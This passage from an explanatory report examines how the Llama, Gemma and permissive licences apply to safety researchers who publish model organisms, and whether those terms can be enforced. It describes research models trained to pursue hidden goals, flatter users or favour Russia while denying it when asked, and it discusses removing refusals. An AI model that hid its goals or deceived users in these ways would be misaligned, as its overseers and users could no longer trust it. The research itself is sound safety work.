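Someone who publishes the examples as a dataset can easily leave out the naming rule, because no clause of the licence requires them to mention it. A second group may then train a model on the dataset without ever using Llama. That group has not accepted Meta's terms, so it is hard to see how the contract could require it to put "Llama" in the model's name.

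### Passing on a Gemma model

Google's terms for Gemma 3 and earlier models set four conditions on distribution, including the three described here. A group that distributes a model must give recipients a copy of the terms. It must put prominent notices on any files it modified, saying that it changed them. It must also include a "Notice" text file stating that Gemma is subject to Google's terms, unless outsiders only use the model through a hosted service.

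The remaining and most demanding condition is a true flow-down term. The group must include Google's use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the use or distribution of the model, and must notify recipients that the restrictions apply. Publishing the weights under a short licence that repeats the restrictions is safer than publishing them without any agreement. Without one, the group could argue that there is nothing to put the provision in, but it would still have to give the notice, and Google clearly wants later users to be bound. The group may set extra or different terms for its own modifications as long as they don't conflict with Google's.

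Google defines derivatives more broadly than Meta does. "Model Derivatives" include modifications of Gemma and works based on it, so an adapter for Gemma is almost certainly covered, even if copyright law would not treat it as a derivative work. They also include any other model to which someone transfers patterns from Gemma's weights or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". Google gives distillation and training on synthetic data as examples, so a model can be a Gemma derivative without containing any of Gemma's weights.

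Gemma's outputs are not derivatives, and Google claims no rights in them. A dataset of Gemma's answers can therefore be released without a copy of the terms, but a model trained on that dataset may have to include one. As with Llama, a group that knows only the dataset may not realise this.

Google's naming policy is nearly the opposite of Meta's. In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks developers to keep "gemma" out of a model's name and put it later in the repository path or in the description. The terms do not list these guidelines among the conditions for distribution, but they do not grant any right to use Google's trademarks or to suggest its endorsement.

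### Apache 2.0 and MIT

The permissive licences require much less. MIT requires copies to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires a notice on modified files and the attributions from any NOTICE file that came with the original. Both let the group release its own changes under different terms. Neither covers text that a model generates, so training a second model on an Apache-licensed model's answers creates no obligations under that licence.

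| Condition on release | Llama 3.1 to 4 | Gemma 3 and earlier | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice on modified files | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate notice file | With copies of Meta's files | Yes, except for hosted services | Only if the original has one | No |
| Public display | "Built with Llama" | None | None | None |
| Model name | Must begin with "Llama" | Guidelines ask to leave out "gemma" | No rule | No rule |
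| Use restrictions written into later agreements | No express duty | Yes | No | No |
| Model trained only on outputs | Name must begin with "Llama" | A derivative if meant to perform like Gemma | No rule | No rule |

### From a Llama organism to a Gemma student

Suppose a university group trains Llama 3.3 70B to pursue a hidden goal and publishes the result as an adapter. It also publishes several thousand of the model's answers as a dataset. It then trains a Gemma 3 model on the dataset to see whether the hidden goal carries over, and publishes this student model too.

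The adapter's name should begin with "Llama", and its page should link to the Llama 3.3 licence and show the words "Built with Llama" near the top. If the group uploads Meta's tokenizer with the adapter, it should also include the Notice file. The group could license its own modifications under MIT, but Meta's terms would still apply to the base model, so a page labelled only "MIT" would mislead people.

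Publishing an adapter has the practical advantage that anyone who wants to run it must get Llama 3.3 separately, and will usually come across Meta's terms in the process. If the group merged the adapter into the base model and published the complete weights, recipients would get all of Llama in one download, about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, and might never visit one of Meta's pages. Every release condition would also clearly apply.

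The dataset doesn't have to include any document from Meta, and Google's terms don't yet apply to it, so the group can choose its licence. It would be considerate to name Llama 3.3 as the source on the dataset's page and mention the naming rule, because later users have no other way to learn of it. Going by the wording, the answers seem to me to be outputs of Meta's materials, because running the group's altered model means running Meta's weights with the adapter added. Someone might argue otherwise because the group altered the model.

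The student is a modified Gemma model, so all four of Google's conditions apply to it, including the duty to write the use restrictions into any licence. Because the group trained it on Llama's outputs, its name must also begin with "Llama", even though it contains none of Meta's weights. A name such as "Llama-Hidden-Goal", with "gemma-3" later in the repository path, would meet both companies' terms. The student needs no "Built with Llama" label, and Meta's licence doesn't require the group to pass on Meta's use policy with it.

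The position changes if the teacher is Gemma 3 and the student is a Qwen model under Apache 2.0. Whether the student becomes a Gemma derivative depends on the words "perform similarly to Gemma". If the group wanted to copy Gemma's general abilities, the student is a derivative and has to carry Google's list of forbidden uses, even though Apache 2.0 has no such list.

If the group copied only the hidden goal, there is a good argument that the student is not a derivative. Google defines "Gemma" as the models it released, which have no hidden goal, so a student that acquires one performs less like Gemma in that respect. But training on thousands of a model's answers also tends to transfer its style and some of its knowledge, and Google could point to that resemblance. The definition depends on the purpose of the training, so the group should record that purpose before it starts.

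Google's part of the problem does not arise when Gemma 4 is the teacher or the student, because its licence, Apache 2.0, has no such definition. A Gemma 4 student trained on Llama's answers would still need a name beginning with "Llama".

### Hugging Face's own rules

A group that publishes on Hugging Face also accepts the site's *Terms of Service* (2022), under which uploaders promise that they have the right to post their files. Making a repository public gives every user a permanent licence to use, distribute and adapt its contents through the site. If the files come with a "reasonable and customary license", they are meant to stay under it, and neither the site nor the uploader may remove the reference to it.

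An upload to Hugging Face with no licence is still subject to terms. Users get the site's general permission for whatever the uploading group owns, but the group cannot give away Meta's or Google's rights. Hugging Face's terms give an open-source licence as their example of a customary licence. Llama's licence is not open source, but it is so common on the site that it would be strange not to treat it as customary.

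Hugging Face also restricts what a model may do. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes the current rules in *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The rules also restrict anything that attempts to "generate malicious code". A model organism trained on insecure code raises the same question under this rule as under Meta's ban, but here Hugging Face decides, and it can remove files or suspend an account at its own discretion.

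Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes a lighter approach to disputes between users and repository owners, in which the company steps in "only when necessary". This gives researchers some reassurance but does not grant them an exemption.

Groups that want more control over who downloads a model can gate it. As Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains, repositories are open by default, but if the owner turns on gating, each user must log in and share a username and email address before downloading. The owner can approve everyone automatically or review requests one at a time, and can add questions and checkboxes. The owner can also block a user later, which prevents new downloads but does not remove copies the user already has.

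Neither the Llama licence nor the Gemma terms require a gate on downloads. A gate is most useful for Gemma, because a ticked box is good evidence that a user accepted the use restrictions. It also helps the group answer a complaint that it allowed others to misuse Llama. An optional setting blocks users with EU IP addresses, which might suit a derivative of Llama 4 because Meta excludes EU licensees.

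Gating a model makes it harder for other researchers to use and review. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so every member of a laboratory has to apply. A peer reviewer checking a gated model must reveal an account to the model's authors, which is hard to reconcile with anonymous review.

### What safety researchers have released

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the largest published sets of model organisms, made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked. They released the models with the training data and code so that others could compare methods of uncovering hidden behaviours.

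They also trained Qwen 3 versions of the models. The paper gives their size as 14 billion parameters, while the announcement on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog gives 32 billion. The difference matters for repeating the work but not for the licence question. The announcement links to the models and the code but mentions no licence or conditions of access.

The Hugging Face account auditing-agents, which holds models from this project, listed 154 models and 53 datasets in June 2026. Its Qwen models have names that begin with "qwen". Meta's rule would have required those names to begin with "Llama" if Llama had written the demonstrations of bad behaviour used to train the models, but a version of Claude wrote them.

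One related release, auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, was a 3.31-gigabyte Llama adapter trained for one of the 14 behaviours. Its name began with "llama", as Meta requires. In September 2025, six months before the announcement, its page had no licence tag or gate, and its files included a tokenizer but no licence or Notice file.

If the tokenizer was Meta's, the upload should have included the Notice file. The missing licence file does not prove a breach, because Meta accepts a link to the licence and the repository's README could have contained one. A single early upload is also weak evidence of how the group handled the final set. But such omissions are to be expected when researchers upload dozens of adapters by script, and this one would have taken minutes to fix.

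No single licence label is right for a collection that mixes base models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), for example, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The Llama models need the label and name that Meta requires, and the Gemma 3 models need Google's use restrictions. For Qwen models under Apache 2.0, it is enough to keep the notices and mark the changes.

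### How licences get lost

Developers outside safety research often drop a model's terms when they release models derived from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive. For example, models under the Llama 3 licence tended to be the ancestors of models labelled Apache 2.0, and were rarely their descendants.

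Uploaders fill in the licence label themselves, and some may have meant it to cover only their own changes. But a Gemma 3 derivative released with only an Apache label would breach Google's terms, because Apache 2.0 contains none of the use restrictions that the uploader must pass on. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply.

The losses look even greater when models reach applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, a permissive licence replaced restrictive terms. Licences written for AI models, which typically restrict how a model is used, were kept in only 0.4% of cases.

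These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. A program's own code can properly carry an MIT licence while the model it loads stays under Meta's terms, and many programs download the model from Hugging Face rather than include a copy. Jewitt and colleagues recognise that the code may have a different licence, but point out that AI licences commonly require the application to include the original terms. The figures are better evidence that people who find a model through an application will not learn about its restrictions there.

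Training data is harder still to trace. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, although the site has a field for this. Meta's naming rule and Google's definition of a derivative both depend on where training examples came from, so for most models an outsider cannot tell from the declared information whether either applies. A safety group that wants to build on someone else's model organism should therefore look up the base model's licence itself and ask the organism's authors which model wrote the training data.

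## Can the terms be enforced, and have they deterred safety research?

The consequences of breaking a model's licence terms depend partly on what Meta or Google could win in court, and partly on how far researchers, conferences and universities respect terms that no court has tested. Breaking the terms can look harmless because so many developers drop the licence when they re-upload a model.

A company could sue a researcher for copying the weights without permission (copyright infringement) or for breaking a promise (breach of contract). Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that either claim would succeed. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they conclude that many open-weight licences with rules on responsible use are probably unenforceable in the United States. Later rulings have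 weakened part of their contract argument but have not affected their copyright argument.

### Copyright in the weights

Henderson and Lemley's first objection to copyright in weights is that the weights have no human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an AI system to a client instructing an artist: the person says what they want, but the machine determines how the result looks. They see training as similar, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Their second objection is that US copyright does not protect a procedure or method of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

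Meta's best reply would probably be to compare weights to compiled software. Since the 1980s, US courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read it. Weights are also numbers that a computer processes, and people who download them copy the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program somebody wrote, whereas weights aren't translated from anything a person wrote.

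A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights embody that selection. But the United States has no separate right in databases, and most developers collect and filter their data automatically. The argument would also help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for copying their work. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that courts in Munich and London disagree on whether weights can be an infringing copy of the works used in training. Neither court decided whether the developer owns the weights.

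Even if copyright protects the weights, their owner cannot enforce every licence term through a copyright suit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, looks for a connection between the broken term and one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Meta could probably show that connection for its ban on removing safety measures, because the ban restricts how people adapt the model. Its ban on deceiving others would be harder to enforce this way, because it restricts what people do with the model's answers.

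Meta has used copyright against people who shared its weights by sending takedown notices rather than suing. It sent the notices in March 2023 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to have unofficial copies of the first Llama model removed. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as the model spread and some recipients contested the notices.

A research group that publishes a model organism is more likely to face a takedown notice than a lawsuit. Hosting sites usually remove the files when they receive a notice, to protect themselves from liability. The group can send a counter-notice, and the site can then restore the files after about two weeks unless the complainant sues. A complainant such as Meta would not have to prove that it owns a copyright unless the group contested the removal.

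### Contract and people who never clicked

A contract claim avoids the question of copyright, but the company must prove that the researcher agreed to the terms. This is easy if the researcher accepted them on Llama's official download page, and much harder if they used a copy that someone else uploaded with the terms altered or missing. Courts are also reluctant to enforce restrictions that follow a product to later owners.

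Meta tries to close this gap with a licence that treats any use of the model as acceptance. US courts often enforce such terms, but most first ask whether the user had reasonable notice. Safety researchers would struggle to deny having had notice, because their papers normally name the exact model and version, and sometimes the licence. The third-party problem therefore protects an anonymous downloader better than a published researcher.

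It also protects people who train only on a published dataset of a model's answers, because Henderson and Lemley see no way for the model's terms to attach to the text.

### Does federal law override the contract?

A valid contract can still be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law in areas that Congress has reserved. Contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. It can do so even when the material has no copyright. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to recreate rights that Congress chose not to grant.

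American courts disagree on when copyright law preempts a contract claim. In 1996 the appeals court in Chicago held that a contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone. On that view, preemption rarely defeats a contract claim. In 2022 the appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it does not own. Genius had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service, but the court held that the claim was about reproduction, which is a matter for copyright law.

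Disputes over Llama and Gemma belong in California, where the company's position is better. The legal scholar Guy Rub (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, refers to "a host of" Ninth Circuit cases that reject this defence against contract claims. Rub was writing about a case in which X, formerly Twitter, had sued a company for collecting public posts against X's terms. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, got around the Ninth Circuit cases by asking whether enforcing those terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He decided that it would, because X did not own the posts and was imposing the same terms on hundreds of millions of people who had no chance to negotiate.

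Some of Meta's and Google's terms are more likely to pass this test than others. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to do worst. They also class naming rules for derivatives among the terms that directly concern copying, which counts against Meta's requirement that a derivative model's name begin with "Llama". They give rules on responsible use a better chance, because a ban on malicious code protects public safety rather than simply controlling copies.

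By the same reasoning, Meta's ban on removing safety measures seems more open to challenge than the rest of the policy. Although its purpose is safety, it forbids modifying the model, which is a right copyright law reserves to the owner. The closer a term is to copyright, the easier it is to enforce in a copyright suit, but the harder it is to enforce in a contract suit. If the weights have no copyright, Meta would lose its strongest basis for enforcing the ban and would have to rely on a contract claim, where the ban is weakest.

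Later rulings have not settled whether federal copyright law overrides claims for breach of contract. In March 2026 another federal judge in California, Trina Thompson, considered Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic for collecting its users' posts to train Claude. *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (Crowell, 2026) reports that Thompson held that federal law did not override Reddit's claims, including breach of contract, and sent the case back to state court. Anthropic raised preemption again there in August, and *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge gave no indication of how he would rule. In a separate Reddit case, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment as preempted, as *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) reports. Thompson had held that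 neither kind of claim was preempted. The two judges therefore disagree about these claims, but Meta or Google would sue over their terms for breach of contract, which is a different claim.

Thompson's decision makes it harder to assume that a California court would dismiss a claim over the Llama terms. But Thompson relied partly on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and on the privacy of Reddit's users. Neither point would arise if a researcher downloaded a model that Meta gives away and then retrained it.

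### What the companies could demand

Both companies may terminate the licence of anyone who breaches it, and neither set of terms gives the researcher time to correct the breach. If copyright covers the weights, using them after termination is infringement. If it doesn't, the company has only the researcher's promise to delete the files, which it would have to ask a court to enforce. It would also have to find out whether the researcher had kept a copy, and Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect what people do with them.

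Damages are not much of a threat either. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies could easily calculate their losses from a breach, and Meta seems to lose little when a laboratory makes a free model less honest. An order to withdraw a published model would hurt the group more, because it could no longer share the model organism or use it to answer questions about the paper. Copies that others had already downloaded would remain.

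The Llama licence also requires the licensee to cover claims that third parties bring against Meta because of the licensee's use, with no stated limit on the amount. State law bars many US public universities from making open-ended promises of this kind, so their lawyers might object to the clause even if the experiment raised no concern.

Google's terms for older Gemma models also give it an unusual right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement. But weights stored on a laboratory's own disk are a file of numbers with no off switch, and the software that runs them need not contact Google. Google could build a check into its own software, but researchers could run the same file with other software.

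The clause is easier to enforce where Google or another company still controls access. The terms cover hosted versions of Gemma as well as downloaded copies, so Google could block an account on its own platform. It could also refuse further downloads or ask a hosting site to remove a derivative. A researcher with a saved copy could keep using it, but new collaborators might not be able to get the model.

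Meta's and Google's terms both send disputes to the courts of California, which is convenient for the companies but expensive for almost everyone else. A researcher in Europe or Asia would have to defend the case from a distance or ignore it. If the company won, it would then have to persuade a court in the researcher's country to enforce the judgment.

California's legislature relies on licence termination more than these difficulties justify. According to Henderson and Lemley, the state's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled a system's ability to label its output. They call the rule a best-effort approach that gives people little incentive to comply.

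### Enforcement so far

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce terms on responsible use. Developers had opportunities to sue, because people had used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, which the models' terms almost universally prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but the developers did not.

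*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) likewise describes these clauses as untested in court. It also suggests that developers are unsure about them. The company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion first used a licence that restricted use, switched to an open-source one, and later returned to a restrictive licence.

Companies such as Meta could afford to sue, but doing so could undermine one of their own legal defences. They train their models on text collected from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and when the owners complain, one of their defences is preemption, which Anthropic is using against Reddit. A developer that sued over its own terms would have to argue against that defence, and a loss might set a precedent that weakened everyone's terms. The choice is especially difficult for Meta, because it also wants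 to stop outsiders from collecting posts on Facebook and Instagram.

A researcher who retrains a model to study it would make a poor target for a first lawsuit. The experiment does no obvious harm, the company would appear to be suppressing criticism, and a judge might adopt the narrow reading of the use policy, under which the experiment was never a breach. None of this protects a researcher who publishes a model that criminals then use.

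### Have the terms deterred anyone?

Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms may discourage honest researchers without stopping anyone else. Their example is Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures, which has no exception for good-faith research. But much of their evidence concerns hosted services, where the company can close an account.

The best-documented case involved Midjourney, which sells access to an image generator. Its terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed somebody's intellectual property and this cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You". Researchers investigating whether image models reproduced copyrighted work complained that this threat would discourage their research, and Midjourney removed the threat.

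Scientists also obey terms for reasons other than the risk of a lawsuit. Experiments by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which Henderson and Lemley cite, suggest that people feel bound by a contract even when a court would not enforce it. Machine learning researchers have described training on another company's outputs as "stealing". A prominent researcher reportedly left Google because he believed it was training a model on ChatGPT's answers, which Google denied.

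Yet many others have ignored the same restriction. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT's answers to develop competing models, but researchers published many datasets made from those answers. One of the resulting models was GPT4All.

Published work on model organisms also suggests that the Llama and Gemma terms have not stopped this kind of research. AuditBench includes Llama models, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues used both Llama and Gemma. Anthropic competes with Meta and so has more reason than most to fear a complaint from it, yet it announced AuditBench on its own blog. Unless Anthropic had private permission, its lawyers apparently considered the risk acceptable.

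These examples are weaker evidence about experiments that remove refusals, which are harder to defend under the terms. Published papers also can't show how many projects researchers dropped, moved to another model or kept private because of a licence. The evidence suggests that the terms have not prevented researchers from publishing deceptive or misaligned Llama models, but may have influenced which models they chose and what they released.

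### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Researchers who look for security flaws in software already have some protection of this kind. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first was not to take legal action against research that was done in good faith, served the public interest and followed established rules for disclosing flaws. The second was not to close the accounts of people doing such research.

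Their most important condition was that a company not judge good faith "at the sole discretion" of its own staff, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a researcher's findings might decide that the researcher had not acted in good faith.

The commitment not to close researchers' accounts does not help someone who works on downloaded weights, because they have no account to close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) also describes the threat as a ban on researchers who expose flaws. The legal commitment could help people who work with open weights, but only if the company applied it to the model's licence. A promise not to sue people who test Meta's chatbot would not necessarily cover someone who retrained Llama and published the result.

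Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In 2024 it considered one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, including their harmful or biased outputs. Supporters pointed to an open letter calling for legal protection. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and several academics argued that the large number of signatories showed a high likelihood of a chilling effect (HPC and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). The letter is good evidence that researchers were worried, but it does not show how many abandoned a study.

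Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. Under the standard in Federal Register (2024), the evidence must show that the conditions for an exemption more likely than not exist. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that there was too little evidence that Section 1201 had significantly deterred this research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter also found that the problems came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from the law on technical locks. NTIA, the government's adviser on telecommunications policy, had supported enabling the research.

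The Copyright Office's reasons for refusing the exemption were more useful to people who work on open weights than the exemption would have been. Henderson and Lemley read its decision to mean that bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning it to avoid them, does not violate Section 1201. They reach a similar conclusion about the federal law against computer hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, that law has applied to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, and someone who has downloaded the weights already has access to the whole model.

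The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques, such as breaking encryption for research unrelated to security, may still be illegal. This rarely matters for ordinary open weights, which are not encrypted. But neither the decision nor an exemption would have changed anyone's contract with Meta or Google.

The most recent scheme is also voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations can use it to authorise testing of their AI systems and give the testers legal protection. CyberScoop reports that the scheme extends to fields such as AI safety, and compares it to the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research.

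A framework like this can protect researchers only from organisations that adopt it. It also best suits someone who finds a flaw in a company's running system and reports it privately. A group that builds a model organism creates the flaw itself and wants to publish the model, so a licence clause permitting good-faith research would help it more.

### Conference checklists and lawyers

Many safety researchers submit their work to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In its checklist, authors report whether they credited the creators of the models, code and data they used, and whether they stated and respected the licences and terms of use. They answer yes, no or not applicable and justify the answer. The checklist appears with the published paper.

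NeurIPS asks authors whether they respected a model's terms, regardless of whether a court would enforce them. An author who removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 must therefore decide whether doing so respected Meta's policy, even if Meta would never sue. The author could answer yes, relying on the narrow reading of the policy. Answering no with a good explanation is not in itself a ground for rejection, but few authors will want to publish a statement that they broke a licence. The answer could also matter in a contract dispute, because it shows that the authors knew about the terms.

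Peer reviewers' check of licence compliance is not very strict. Reviewers are machine learning experts with little reason to compare six versions of a use policy or look for a missing Notice file. The check probably affects research mainly at an earlier stage, when researchers who expect a question about licence terms choose a model that makes it easy to answer.

Lawyers usually get involved before reviewers do, particularly in companies. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, calls licensing "the threshold issue" for many organisations that want to use open-weight models, ahead of copyright and regulation. It warns that developers increasingly write their own licences, which impose duties well beyond keeping a copyright notice.

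Custom licences each take time to read and are easy to misunderstand. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* says they create compliance risk for companies' legal teams, whereas Apache 2.0 is widely used and understood. It also says that the Llama licence prohibits using Llama to train competing models. In July 2024, Meta dropped its general ban on using outputs to train other models, so a lawyer who relied on the article might forbid an experiment that the current licence allows.

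A lawyer also has different incentives from the researcher. If the lawyer approves a project and Meta complains, the university may face legal costs and damage to its relations with a company that funds research or hires graduates, whereas a refusal means that the researcher loses time or has to redesign the study. Henderson and Lemley's argument that the terms are probably unenforceable may not change the lawyer's mind, because some risk remains and the university would have to pay to prove the point. The researcher can usually end the discussion by choosing a model under Apache 2.0, a licence the lawyer has approved many times before.

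## How far does Western safety research rely on Qwen and DeepSeek models, and why?

Researchers who want to avoid licensing questions often end up using a Qwen model, because Alibaba has released so many under Apache 2.0. Qwen is the most used open-weight family by most measures. It is harder to tell how much Western safety researchers depend on it, because the large counts cover all users of open models, or all scientists who use them. DeepSeek gets more political attention than Qwen, but safety researchers appear to use its models far less.

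### Downloads, derivatives and workloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama. The report also recorded which base model people named when they uploaded a derivative. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

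Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds a year, while a laboratory that saves a copy adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads. The count of derivatives is less noisy because Lambert and Brand excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to another file format. They still attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam.

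Alibaba says its models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months and have more than 300,000 derivatives, as reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The article compares the downloads with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, but those two figures come from Hugging Face, so the comparison is uneven. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, according to Constellation Research, which is about half of Alibaba's number but still 4.7 times the number for Llama.

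China's share of downloads also depends on which downloads are counted. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, put it at 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for the United States. Hugging Face (2026) gives 41% for the past year, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for popular new models.

The best data on workloads come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models and records how much text each model processes. Among the most used open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Fedasiuk (2026) says in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models grew from 1% of all AI workloads worldwide in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, but gives no method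 for these figures.

Download counts, OpenRouter usage and counts of derivative models barely capture safety research. A safety group might download Qwen once and experiment on it for a year on its own machines. That would add one download, no OpenRouter usage, and no derivative unless the group publishes a model.

### Models used in published papers

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) comes closer by counting models in scientific papers. Dunivin, at the University of Stuttgart, searched the full text of 21 million papers for the names of language models, then used a trained classifier to separate authors who used a model from those who only mentioned one. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026.

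| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (proprietary) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models) | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Papers that use only one model family are better evidence of what researchers prefer, because papers that compare several families tend to include all the well-known ones. The difference is clearest for DeepSeek, which researchers often test alongside other models but seldom choose as their only one.

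Many of the Qwen papers come from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Another 18.5% of the papers with no such link used other open-weight models, and the rest used proprietary ones.

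The 9.2% is probably too low. Dunivin could find an author's country for 77.1% of all single-family papers but for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026, so the estimate's sample underrepresents Qwen papers. The estimate also covers every field. An economist who needs to sort documents can use GPT online, whereas a safety researcher who wants to retrain a model or study its internals usually needs the weights. Safety researchers therefore probably use Chinese models more than other scientists do. Still, scientists outside China who wanted open weights chose a non-Chinese family more often than not, which suggests that they have alternatives.

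Researchers in the US and China also rely on each other's models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) summarises WIRED's count across more than 5,000 NeurIPS conference papers. Qwen models were part of more than 60 papers by US authors, and Llama was a key part of more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions.

### Thirteen safety papers

None of these counts separates out safety research. The table further down lists the main models in a convenience sample of thirteen safety papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the 2026 papers came from searches for Qwen, several are about emergent misalignment, and none comes from Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. The sample also includes non-Western authors. It therefore can't show how often Western safety research uses Qwen, but it does show what researchers use these models for and why some chose them.

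People at Anthropic use Chinese models even though they can experiment on the company's own. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B for three of the ten, and on small American models from Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for the other seven. When the researchers tackled all ten problems at once on much larger models, they used Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-32B, which is from the Chinese company Zhipu. They also tested the approach on an early version of Claude, which outsiders can't do.

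Qwen has become the usual choice for research on emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct "the standard open-weight model organism" and uses it so that the results can be compared with earlier work. Most of the models in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) needed no new training, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues had already published suitable ones based on Qwen2.5-14B. The paper also replaces GPT-4o, which Betley's team had used to judge how misaligned an answer was, with Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers ran their own copy on their own hardware, so no company can retire it.

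Published derivatives also attract researchers in other areas. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) needed many altered versions of the same model, and collected adapters that other people had already uploaded for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B.

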